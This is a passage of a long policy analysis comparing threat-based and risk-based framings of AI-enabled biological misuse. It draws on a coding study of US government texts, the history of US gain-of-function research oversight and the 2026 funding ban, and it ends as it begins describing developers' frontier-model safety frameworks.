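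Beck also thinks that the language of risk changes how people see one another. They no longer see others as good or evil but as "only more or less risky", with everyone posing some risk. This is worse in one respect than ordinary suspicion, because an innocent person can answer an accusation but can't prove that they pose no risk.

*Pre-crime, regulation, and counter-terrorism* considers whether the monitoring is proportionate by comparing the 52 people killed by terrorism in the United Kingdom over the previous decade with the numbers who die each year on the roads, at work or by falling down the stairs. It concludes that political stories about risk shape security decisions as much as firm evidence does. However, a low death toll over ten years is a poor guide to the risk of a rare attack that might kill thousands. But if officials dismiss every such figure for that reason, no amount of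 experience could persuade them that they were watching too many people.

Much of the monitoring needs no emergency powers. Didier Bigo, a French scholar of policing whom Aradau and van Munster discuss, argued that securitization happens mostly through the everyday work of police and other security professionals, who use statistics to decide which dangers matter. If Bigo is right, the absence of exceptional measures is not very reassuring.

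Another objection is that riskification lets experts decide questions that belong to the public. Morsut and Engen say that riskification replaces emergency with long-term "societal engineering", which they define, following Odeyemi, as "the purposive guidance of the public" toward certain ways of thinking about dangers. If officials guide people toward a view of a danger, those people are not really deciding what to do about it. Morsut and Engen also say that the experts are not neutral, because their training and shared beliefs influence what they identify as a risk and how they measure it.

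Aradau and van Munster's evidence doesn't fit this complaint neatly. Beck had hoped that awareness of uncontrollable risks would make politics more democratic, with slow public debate about expert knowledge. Aradau and van Munster instead found fast decisions by political leaders who had stopped relying on experts, as Blair's defense of the Iraq war shows. In the same system, specialists can run the daily screening and leaders can take over when evidence is lacking. The public has little say in either case. Critics who argue from evidence that an attack is unlikely may not persuade leaders who act on the worst case. The sociologist Charles Tilly, for example, gave a good reason to think another attack on the scale of September 11 unlikely when he pointed out that such attacks need funding and training that small groups lack.

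These drawbacks vary widely between measures. *The Uncertain Promise of Risk*, which is mainly about criminal justice, warns against treating all uses of risk as the same. It suggests asking, among other questions, whether a technique includes or excludes people and whether it makes one group safer only at another's expense. A vaccination program and preventive detention both reduce risk, but the vaccine protects the person who receives it, while detention protects everyone except the detainee. The article still concludes that a democratic politics of security may be more promising than a politics of risk.

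Governments also may not deliver the long-term policy that is supposed to justify these costs. *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks* examined British policy through official language and focus groups with security experts and policymakers. It found that recasting climate change as a security risk had skewed policy toward short-term decisions, which did little about the longer-term dangers. The study covers one country and one issue, but it suggests that a government can adopt the vocabulary of risk without planning further ahead.

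### How much of Corry's claim survives

Corry has a good answer to the mixed cases. His three grammars are ideal types, simplified models that real policies match only in part. The war in Afghanistan combined attacking an enemy with changing the conditions that help him, but that doesn't refute the difference between the two. The distinction helps to describe the war, since it separates the campaign against al-Qaeda from the state-building that followed. This answer lets Corry keep his concepts, but ideal types don't predict anything, so he still needs separate evidence that governments behave with more restraint when they talk about risk.

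Corry can also say that he acknowledged the dangers of risk politics from the start. These could include permanent insecurity and rule by experts. They count against anyone who goes further than Corry and recommends riskification as a safe alternative to securitization.

The evidence for the prediction is mixed. Governments broke rules over terrorism while talking about risk, whereas *Politics for the day after tomorrow* found that even apocalyptic language about climate change seldom led to exceptional measures. A government's vocabulary therefore seems to be a poor guide to what it will do. One plausible explanation is that terrorism involves people whom governments can detain, exclude or bomb, and climate change mostly does not. Two issues are too few to establish this, and they differ in other ways, including the political commitments of the governments involved. Still, the explanation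 fits Corry's emphasis on the type of cause better than Clapton's emphasis on certainty and time, since both dangers are uncertain and lie largely in the future.

Treating a danger as a risk does not always prevent emergency measures. It can encourage restraint, because a government that describes a danger as a set of conditions has a reason to change those conditions but no immediate reason to break rules or act against anyone in particular. This restraint depends on the government also choosing to tolerate some remaining risk and to require that the state prove its case against anyone it restricts. A government that insists on zero risk and makes suspects prove their innocence can adopt the same exceptional measures as one that declares an existential threat, and on weaker evidence.

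## How government and expert texts describe the danger from AI

Proposals to treat AI as a risk instead of a threat assume that officials and experts now describe it as a threat. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyzes 25 texts to examine how far this is true in the United States. Both authors work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, a research organization that supported the study. They use "securitization" in the wide sense of Diez and his colleagues, so their "threat-based securitization" is roughly what this report calls securitization, and their "risk-based securitization" is roughly Corry's riskification.

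### Twenty-five texts and thirty codes

The texts came from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the government documents by searching department websites for papers that explicitly discussed AI alongside national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They labeled passages with codes such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary". They drew the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading, for a total of thirty. They then counted how often each code occurred and how often two codes occurred together, and read the passages behind the most significant pairs.

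They identified threat language by explicit talk of security threats and urgent calls for action. In government texts, they also looked for a clear antagonist. They identified risk language by references to underlying causes of harm, everyday dangers, risk measurement and conventional regulation.

Across the corpus, "risk" occurred 1,135 times, "threat" 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. Because "risk" is three times as common as "threat", the difference in rates is smaller, at about 5.8 times per 100 uses of "risk" and 1.8 per 100 uses of "threat". "Militarization" was expected to be linked to "threat", but it accompanied "threat" only slightly more often than "risk" (2.9 and 2.4 times per 100 uses). It accompanied "adversary" 7.1 times per 100 uses, while "regulation" appeared with "adversary" only once. The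 word "adversary" therefore separates the two kinds of language much better than "threat" does, which fits Corry's emphasis on threatening outsiders.

The study can't show how common either kind of language is in American writing about AI, because the authors picked government documents that already discussed security, risks or threats. Even so, two texts used neither, including a State Department statement from September 2024. The authors say they chose CNN and *The New York Times* for their press sample, but their reference list contains no article from either, and the news pieces they cite come from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Science Media Centre. They don't list all 25 texts or all thirty codes, so nobody else can repeat the analysis exactly.

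They also report no measure of agreement between coders, although deciding whether a sentence expresses urgency, for example, takes judgment. Suppose two people each label 60 of 100 passages as risk and 40 as threat, and they agree on 80. They would be expected to agree on 52 by chance, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which is only moderate. Without a figure like this, readers can't tell how much of the result depends on one person's reading.

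### The 2023 executive order and the 2019 commission report

The clearest contrast in the study is between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32 percent of all codings in the order and 3.34 percent in the commission's report. "Militarization" made up 1.60 percent in the order and 10.67 percent in the report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the report. They class the report as threat-based and the order as risk-based.

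The order lists biotechnology first among AI's "most pressing security risks", followed by cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this as more than ordinary policy because the order identifies national security as what needs protection and treats AI differently from risks that seem less severe.

They suggest that institutions explain most of the contrast, since defense bodies look for enemies and civilian departments look for things to regulate. They also consider the party in power, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They call this evidence inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on the government's own use of AI favored the risk framing.

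The two documents differ in author, year, subject and purpose, so comparing them cannot settle the question. An executive order gives instructions to agencies, so it will be full of regulation, and a commission on national security will write about the military. In a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares neutral briefings for legislators, "militarization" accounts for 43.7 percent of codings, four times the commission's share. That report is about AI and national security, so the score may reflect only what Congress wanted to read about. A better test would compare two institutions writing about the same danger in the same year.

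As in counter-terrorism, the wording of a policy does not reliably show what powers it relies on. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report on the training and testing of their largest models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think this duty fits within normal politics, because drug makers and aircraft manufacturers face similar ones. They expect that a government would need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

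### Two appeals on behalf of humanity

Most of the scientific and technical texts describe a danger to humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver call this macrosecuritization, securitization on behalf of something larger than a state. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found some versions of it that present the danger as a threat and others that present it as a risk.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a one-sentence statement from May 2023 as their example of threat-based framing. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published it, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based because it names an existential danger, calls for urgent action and compares AI with nuclear war, a danger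 that has led governments to adopt exceptional measures before.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, as their example of risk-based language. They class the statements this way because the scientists seek a place for AI on governments' ordinary agendas and don't ask for extraordinary measures. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 did warn of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", which is hardly milder than the extinction statement, but they also said that technical research and "a prudent international governance regime" could mitigate most of the danger.

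It is unclear whether the extinction statement presents AI as a threat or as a risk. It names no enemy and proposes no exceptional measure, and it compares AI to pandemics, which governments handle largely through standing health programs. Because it contains no remedy, a reader who thinks of nuclear emergencies will see a threat and one who thinks of vaccination will see a risk. The longer statements from the scientific meetings had room for a remedy, which may be the main reason they look different. Neither example deals much with biological misuse in particular. The extinction statement mentions pandemics only as a comparison, and its signatories could have had other dangers in mind.

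The reaction to the statement doesn't look like emergency politics either. In two cases, people who warned of extinction supported policies that break no rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech in September 2023. AlgorithmWatch's critical article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* reports that she praised American companies' "voluntary rules" a few seconds later. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the existential-risk narrative has begun to influence American policy too, and cite a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have created an oversight board, which is a regulatory measure.

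### National rivalry and a shared danger

Some experts instead describe a danger to one group of countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. The essay presents the United States as the representative of a "free world" threatened by rivals such as China. Governments that adopt this view may find it harder to cooperate against dangers that affect everyone.

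The political scientist Nathan Sears studied this conflict. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a security policy with humankind as its referent object and mutual restraint among its methods. In his later doctoral thesis, he asked why great powers so seldom adopt such policies. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, he concluded that rivals put their own power first whenever a national security narrative prevails. Biological weapons are one of the more hopeful cases. *Nathan Sears*, a colleague's tribute, lists them with nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter among the dangers that great powers agreed were existential and required extraordinary action.

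Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national and global security can also support each other, and biology is their main example. A government that sees AI-assisted biological weapons as a threat to its own territory might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of DNA orders. These measures would also make people in other countries safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with the history of biological weapons, in which states first gave up their programs out of self-interest and only later negotiated a treaty.

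American restraint did not remove the danger from the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. Safeguards on AI models are a stronger example because they don't depend on a rival's good faith. A safeguard that stops a model from helping with a pathogen applies to foreign and domestic users alike. But this example doesn't show that securitization is useful, since a government can require such safeguards through ordinary legislation.

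A claim about a rival can also lead to weaker safeguards. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* argues that competition with China "makes American dominance essential" and that the United States can't give up its technological advantage for the sake of caution. The same report recommends licensed auditors for AI models and universal screening of synthetic DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the units of a DNA strand. The report treats the danger from biology as a reason for new rules and the danger from China as a reason to limit them, a difference that a study would miss if it counted both as "security language".

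### The proposal to recast threats as risks

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend that governments first stop presenting AI as a threat and manage it as a lasting risk, with precautions that don't require emergency powers. Over time, governments would move AI into ordinary politics. The authors expect the first step to make international agreements easier, because governments can treat a risk as serious without naming an enemy.

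They concede that talk of risk can spread a vague and permanent sense of insecurity, make people accept it as normal and encourage them to police themselves. They also acknowledge that the plan needs trust between rival states, transparent and standardized ways of managing risk, and rules that keep up with the technology. Threat language, they concede, can bring about fast action when time is short.

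The coding records how people wrote about AI, so it doesn't test this proposal. The claim that risk management leads to more durable and cooperative policy comes from earlier theory. The second step also has a drawback that the authors don't discuss, which is that legislators could reasonably decide in ordinary bargaining to drop a safeguard against a rare catastrophe.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, raise a more basic objection, which carries extra weight coming from Corry. They warn against replacing threats with risks in security politics while keeping the emergency measures. Because risks are everywhere, this combination could justify controls on almost anything. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say leads toward global surveillance. They add that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and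 that powerful states may present "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells largely avoid this objection because they reject exceptional measures along with threat language, but it would apply to a government that adopted only the language of risk.

Specialists in biology have reached similar recommendations without using the theory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. It advises policymakers against borrowing a single approach from the control of weapons of mass destruction and recommends several layers of defense, from model safeguards to disease surveillance. In a paper for the meeting, Yong-Bee Lim warned that hype about new technologies leads to cycles of "feast-and-famine", which is a practical reason to favor steady funding over alarm.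 But he also wrote that intent matters as much as capability, and a policy that dealt only with the conditions that make harm possible would neglect intent.

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes how AI law in the United States and the European Union is increasingly converging on risk regulation, and sets out to identify the shortcomings of this approach. Lawmakers who treat AI as a risk still have to decide which kind of risk regulation they want.

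### More recent texts on biology

The corpus of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells ends in 2024. Below, this report applies their indicators to three later texts, but only to passages on biology and closely related passages. No second coder has checked this reading.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House published in 2025, warns in a short section called "Invest in Biosecurity" that AI could create "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The section contains neither "risk" nor "threat", so counting those words would detect no framing. "Malicious" appears three times and "screen" or "screening" four times. Most of the proposed measures are conditions on access. Federally funded institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, suppliers would share data about suspicious buyers, and the government would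 keep testing AI models. The section describes a culprit, but nearly everything in it fits Corry's concept of riskification.

The plan's passage on testing advanced models for help with biological and other weapons is closer to threat language. It uses "risk" or "risks" six times, counting the heading, but it also refers to adversaries three times and describes the dangers in American models as a preview of what "foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". The response it proposes is to evaluate models and hire researchers. Whoever wrote the passage may have seen no tension between describing an outside enemy and proposing routine precautions.

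The second text is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed at the request of governments. Its chapter on biological and chemical weapons comes closest to pure risk language. It mentions malicious actors but singles out no rival state, and it stresses "substantial uncertainty" about the size of the danger. Much of the chapter concerns the conditions that make misuse possible. One study it cites found that 23 percent of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5 percent of those were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the top tools. The report's countermeasures include broad-spectrum antivirals and reducing the transmission of pathogens indoors, which would make people less vulnerable whoever the attacker was. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science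 and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so its riskification language does not commit anyone to a program.

In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel at the Atlantic Council with no governmental power, made AI a priority in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, its plan for defending against biological attack and disease. The title continues "winning the race against biological threats", and the panel had held a public meeting on AI and "the Biological Threat". The plan's measures are much calmer than this wording and include disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, model evaluation and DNA screening. Only forensics and attribution, which help to identify an attacker, are mainly about an enemy.

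Authors also adapt their language to their readers. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) presented safeguards against biological weapons as a way to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, warned of a global biological catastrophe and appealed to American competitiveness and leadership. The texts alone don't show whether these organizations saw rivalry as the main issue or were trying to persuade an administration that did.

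The policy changed less than the language. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces the screening requirement for federally funded research from Biden's order, which Trump revoked, through a later Trump order and into the Action Plan. News From The States also describes the two administrations' strategies as similar. If anything, the Action Plan is stricter on screening, since it calls for enforcement where earlier policy relied on voluntary attestation.

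## Gain-of-function research as a historical comparison

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger functions. Most of it is harmless, but a small and disputed part makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent, usually to learn how natural outbreaks might develop. For about twenty years, the United States governed that part through expert reviews, risk assessments and conditions on funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding the dangerous experiments. Kelle and Dando classify American policy before COVID-19 as riskification and the shift after the pandemic as threatification. The earlier period probably provides the best available evidence of how a riskified regime for dangerous biology performs and how it can lose political support.

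### A system built on scientists' judgment

In autumn 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The US National Academies then set up a committee of 17 experts, mostly from biotechnology and the life sciences, to look for ways to reduce the danger of biological attack without holding back medical research. Gerald Fink chaired the committee, and its 2004 report became known as the Fink report.

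The committee discussed three virus experiments that had caused public alarm. In one, Australian scientists who wanted to control plagues of mice accidentally made a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. None of the three worried the committee much. It argued that specialists could have predicted the results, or that publication would help others develop defenses.

The Fink report recommended reviews for seven classes of experiment, including those that would defeat a vaccine or help a pathogen spread. Scientists themselves, local committees that already checked genetic engineering for safety, and journal editors would do most of the work. In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the Fink committee had asked for, proposed a framework whose default was "the unfettered progress and communication of science". The scientist in charge of a project would be the first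 to judge whether someone could misuse it. Making that judgment takes training, which the Fink report had also recommended, and Kelle and Dando say American life scientists still don't receive it systematically.

They call this a weak riskification approach. The label fits, since the committee saw misuse as a diffuse possibility and proposed lasting precautions against it. But scientists did not govern everything themselves, since the Federal Select Agent Program's legally binding regulations control who may possess certain dangerous agents.

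The system's first big test came when two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the H5N1 bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals. The advisory board at first wanted the teams to omit parts of their results from the published papers. It later supported full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both appeared in 2012, and the researchers voluntarily stopped similar work for most of that year.

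The government responded with more review. A March 2012 policy covered research on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In 2013, the health department added criteria for funding H5N1 experiments. The first required that the virus to be made could also arise through natural evolution. Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity policy specialist whose account Kelle and Dando rely on, calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would almost never arise naturally, making it creates a danger and teaches people little about diseases they are likely to face.

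A series of laboratory accidents followed. In the summer of 2014, dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax, forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in an NIH storage room, and news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. Later that year, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It left open the possibility that some experiments should never go ahead.

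The pause led to new review procedures in 2017. Reviewers were supposed to consider the properties of the pathogen that an experiment would produce, instead of relying on a list. A broader policy followed in May 2024 and was due to take effect a year later. Epstein was alarmed that it dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Without that principle, a researcher could argue that an experiment was worth the risk of causing a pandemic because the knowledge it produced might be very useful in a future one. Nobody can quantify that benefit.

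### Four projects in the special review

Epstein found that only four research projects had gone through the special review for the most dangerous experiments. This surprised him because surveys of biosafety professionals suggested that much more such research was under way.

A low number could also mean that such research is rare. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026) describes a review by Gene Godbold and colleagues, who found that only 15 of roughly 20,000 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract met the federal criteria for dangerous gain of function research. But according to the article's full title, most dangerous research is not called gain of function, so a search for the phrase would miss it.

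Neither count shows how many projects should have gone to the special review. A project reached it only if somebody referred it, and the people best placed to do so were the researchers seeking funding and the agency that wanted to fund them. An outsider would have had to check a sample of unreferred projects to find out how many they missed.

The effectiveness of grant conditions depended on enforcement. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, told the Senate in 2024 that researchers in Wuhan had used NIH money in 2017 and 2018 to make a hybrid virus that grew far faster than their grant allowed. The terms required them to stop and report such a result immediately. By his account, they did not, and NIH halted the funding only later.

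### The dispute over a laboratory-caused pandemic

During the funding pause, scientists disagreed about how likely these experiments were to start a pandemic by accident. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a physician who works on biosecurity, estimated the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 teams, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015).

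Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the risk that a laboratory would cause a pandemic by multiplying the rate of staff infections by the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak. American high-containment laboratories that worked with dangerous agents had recorded four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. The chance of a widespread outbreak, estimated from simulations, was between 5 and 60 percent. The resulting risk is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year, or about one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years for a single laboratory. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1 and a 10 percent chance of causing one.

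Fouchier estimated the rate at less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate is about three million times higher.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted to estimate the risk for laboratories in general, so they used records from many of them. Fouchier estimated the risk at his own facility in Rotterdam, which had sealed equipment, vaccinated staff, and plans to isolate and treat anyone exposed. He lowered the probability for each precaution and multiplied the reductions together.

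That method works only if the precautions fail independently. Suppose there is a one in a million chance each year that a worker unknowingly takes the virus out of the building in a mislabeled sample, and a 5 percent chance that this starts a pandemic. The annual chance of a pandemic starting this way is then 5 in 100 million, more than 1,600 times Fouchier's figure, however good the sealed equipment is. The CDC's mistaken flu shipment in 2014 was roughly this kind of error.

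Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. Four infections are too few to give a precise rate, and the true one could easily be 0.05 or 0.5 percent. None of the four involved influenza, and an unusually careful laboratory should do better than average. Still, they started from actual failures, whereas nobody could ever check a figure of 33 billion years. Their question was also closer to the one a government faces, since it has to decide about every laboratory that might apply for money, not just the most careful one.

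Both estimates cover only accidents. The advisory board had begun its H5N1 review by considering deliberate misuse, but it gradually moved on to accidents. Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, two microbiologists whom Kelle and Dando cite, explained that calculating the risk of misuse requires knowing how likely somebody is to try it, and this information often doesn't exist.

### COVID-19 and the end of federal funding

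In 2022, Congress gave the White House authority to issue a binding policy for federally funded research on dangerous pathogens. By then, many people suspected that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American money. At a Senate hearing in June 2024, Ebright argued that it had come from there. Steven Quay, a physician and scientist, agreed, adding that such research brought no benefit and should be banned, though he thought a ban unlikely. Ebright and the Republican senator Mitt Romney agreed that scientists should no longer regulate themselves and that the rules needed the force of law.

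The origin of the virus remains disputed. Kelle and Dando say there is not enough public information to decide, though they describe the testimony for a laboratory origin at length and the opposing testimony hardly at all. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) maintains that the evidence for a natural origin has steadily grown. It also reports that the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, asked in November for an investigation into an influential 2020 paper that favored a natural origin.

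Trump had believed for years that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak. His executive order of May 2025 described unregulated gain-of-function research as a danger to American lives, ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and required a new policy within 120 days. The White House approved the policy on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presented it as the first explicit prohibition of such research.

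The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that aim at any of seven outcomes, or have a "substantial risk" of producing one, if serious harm to society could follow. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns for tighter control, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven come from the Fink report. That report listed them in 2004 as reasons to review an experiment, and the 2026 policy makes them grounds to deny it federal funding.

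If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, a single independent body must review it and confirm that it isn't prohibited. Each year, that body may also audit up to 25 percent of the cases in which researchers declared that their work raised no concern, which addresses the weakness behind Epstein's four projects. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy relies on phrases such as "non-trivial likelihood" rather than a numerical limit on risk, so researchers and reviewers can still disagree about which experiments it covers.

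Critics have focused on this vagueness. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, although he has long wanted tighter rules. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees it as an attempt to intimidate everyone who studies infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Restrictions also extend beyond gain-of-function work. When NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases in October, it barred the network from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

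The new system is still incomplete. The government had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to publish guidance and a list of foreign entities barred from funded research. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefense newsletter, covered feedback on implementation guidance in late September, but there have been no news reports since then that the review body or the list exists. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system is working, so even permissible experiments may have to wait.

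Probably none of this is securitization in the narrow sense. The order's language about danger to American citizens resembles a claim about a threat, but refusing to fund research breaks no obvious rule, and Congress had authorized a binding policy. The measures are also meant to last, with annual reviews inside each institution and a revision at least every four years. Kelle and Dando, whose article was published before the policy appeared, count the order as threatification because it treated the danger as immediate and called for drastic action. That standard is easier to meet than the one for narrow securitization. By Corry's standard, the ban looks more like a severe form of riskification, since it removes a condition that makes harm possible, though its rules on foreign countries are closer to defense against an enemy.

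### Why the old system lost support

Kelle and Dando attribute the change to powerful politicians getting involved and to a growing belief that scientists might have caused the pandemic. Both surely mattered, but the timing suggests they were not enough. The White House had intervened in 2014 and Congress in 2022, and both interventions led to more review. The 2024 policy even dropped one of its main safeguards when the laboratory-leak theory already had wide support. The sharp break came only after Trump returned to office in January 2025. The change of president therefore explains the timing better than the involvement of politicians in general, and beliefs about Wuhan help explain why Trump cared about the subject.

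Party conflict may have mattered more than political attention itself. Franz (2026), in *Getting serious about improving biosafety*, recalls that biosafety and biosecurity once had broad bipartisan support, and warns that politicization could undermine any new system before it becomes established. The two parties could have tightened the rules together, as they often had on biodefense.

The old system's poor record is another explanation. Epstein and Lipsitch were dissatisfied with it long before the order. In January 2025, *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new institution to oversee the field. The old system had reviewed only four projects, which made it hard to defend when critics accused scientists of regulating themselves. But most of these experts wanted better review, so the poor record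 better explains why the system had few defenders than why a ban replaced it.

The pandemic also killed millions of people, which would have made laboratory accidents more frightening wherever the virus came from. Comparing policies in other countries hit by the same pandemic could help separate its effect from that of American politics, but Kelle and Dando examine only the United States.

### A prohibition that scientists requested

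Some scientists, like some politicians, want certain research to stop. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and those of a mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made such a bacterium, and doing so would probably take decades. In December 2024, a large group of scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance. The group recommended that nobody try to create them and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

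Kelle and Dando say the scientists described this prospect as a threat. In Corry's terms, their warning is mostly a claim about conditions, because it doesn't depend on an enemy and applies to well-meaning researchers as much as to anyone else. People can therefore riskify a danger and still ask for a complete ban, rather than the permissive review that the Fink committee preferred.

The scientists' recommendation against making mirror life stands unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This condition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to make mirror life, but allows the ban to be relaxed. The 2026 policy adopted the prohibition in a footnote, which Wain-Hobson welcomed. According to 虎嗅网, scientists are divided, and some object to a ban at this stage.

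Scientists gave up comparatively little by calling for a ban on mirror bacteria, since no medical treatment and few careers depend on them. H5N1 researchers had laboratories, grants and publications to lose, and they generally argued for limited restrictions or none. Experts seem more likely to support a ban before a field has grown up around the dangerous work.

### What carries over to AI

Self-referral is the weakness most likely to recur with AI. A company that decides which of its own models need special safeguards is much like a scientist who decides whether their own project needs special review. If the company reports few positive findings, the danger could be rare or the company might not be looking hard enough. Independent audits of negative findings would help tell which.

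The gain-of-function rules also moved from listing pathogens to describing the properties of what an experiment would produce. Policymakers face a similar choice with AI between naming particular models and defining dangerous abilities. Rules that define abilities cope better with new technology, but the reaction to the 2026 policy shows that people may not know in advance whether such a rule covers them.

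Political support could disappear in a similar way. If many people came to believe that an AI model had helped cause an outbreak, they might turn against voluntary safeguards before investigators established the facts. A developer with good records of its tests and decisions would be in a better position than virologists were after COVID-19.

The dispute over probability applies less well to AI misuse. Lipsitch and Inglesby could start from recorded laboratory infections, but there is no similar record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Attackers, unlike accidents, can also adapt to safeguards.

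Governments also have different means of controlling gain-of-function research and AI. American researchers wrote slightly more than half of the publications on gain-of-function or loss-of-function research between 2000 and 2022, and many of them depend on federal grants, so the US government can stop much of this work by withholding money. It has much less of this power over companies that raise their own capital. The 2026 policy acknowledges that, even in biology, stopping privately funded research would require new legislation. The policy also exempts purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply if someone uses AI to design an agent and then proposes to make it with federal funding. For the software itself, the White House plans only to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring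 AI dangers* (2026).

Bans on AI models would also prevent more beneficial uses. Mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses, and the disputed virus experiments serve a narrow purpose, whereas a general-purpose model may help millions of people with unrelated work. But developers have one advantage over virologists, who may have to create a more transmissible virus to learn whether one is possible. A developer can test a model with harmless tasks and restrict it before anyone outside the company uses it.

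## What company frameworks and laws require

Developers of the most capable AI models publish documents describing which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. Each company writes its own and can change it. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require documents of this kind or set duties alongside them. These texts contain most of the program for governing AI-enabled biological misuse, so they are better evidence of how people treat the danger than speeches and open letters are.

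### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Its lower biological threshold applies to a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background.

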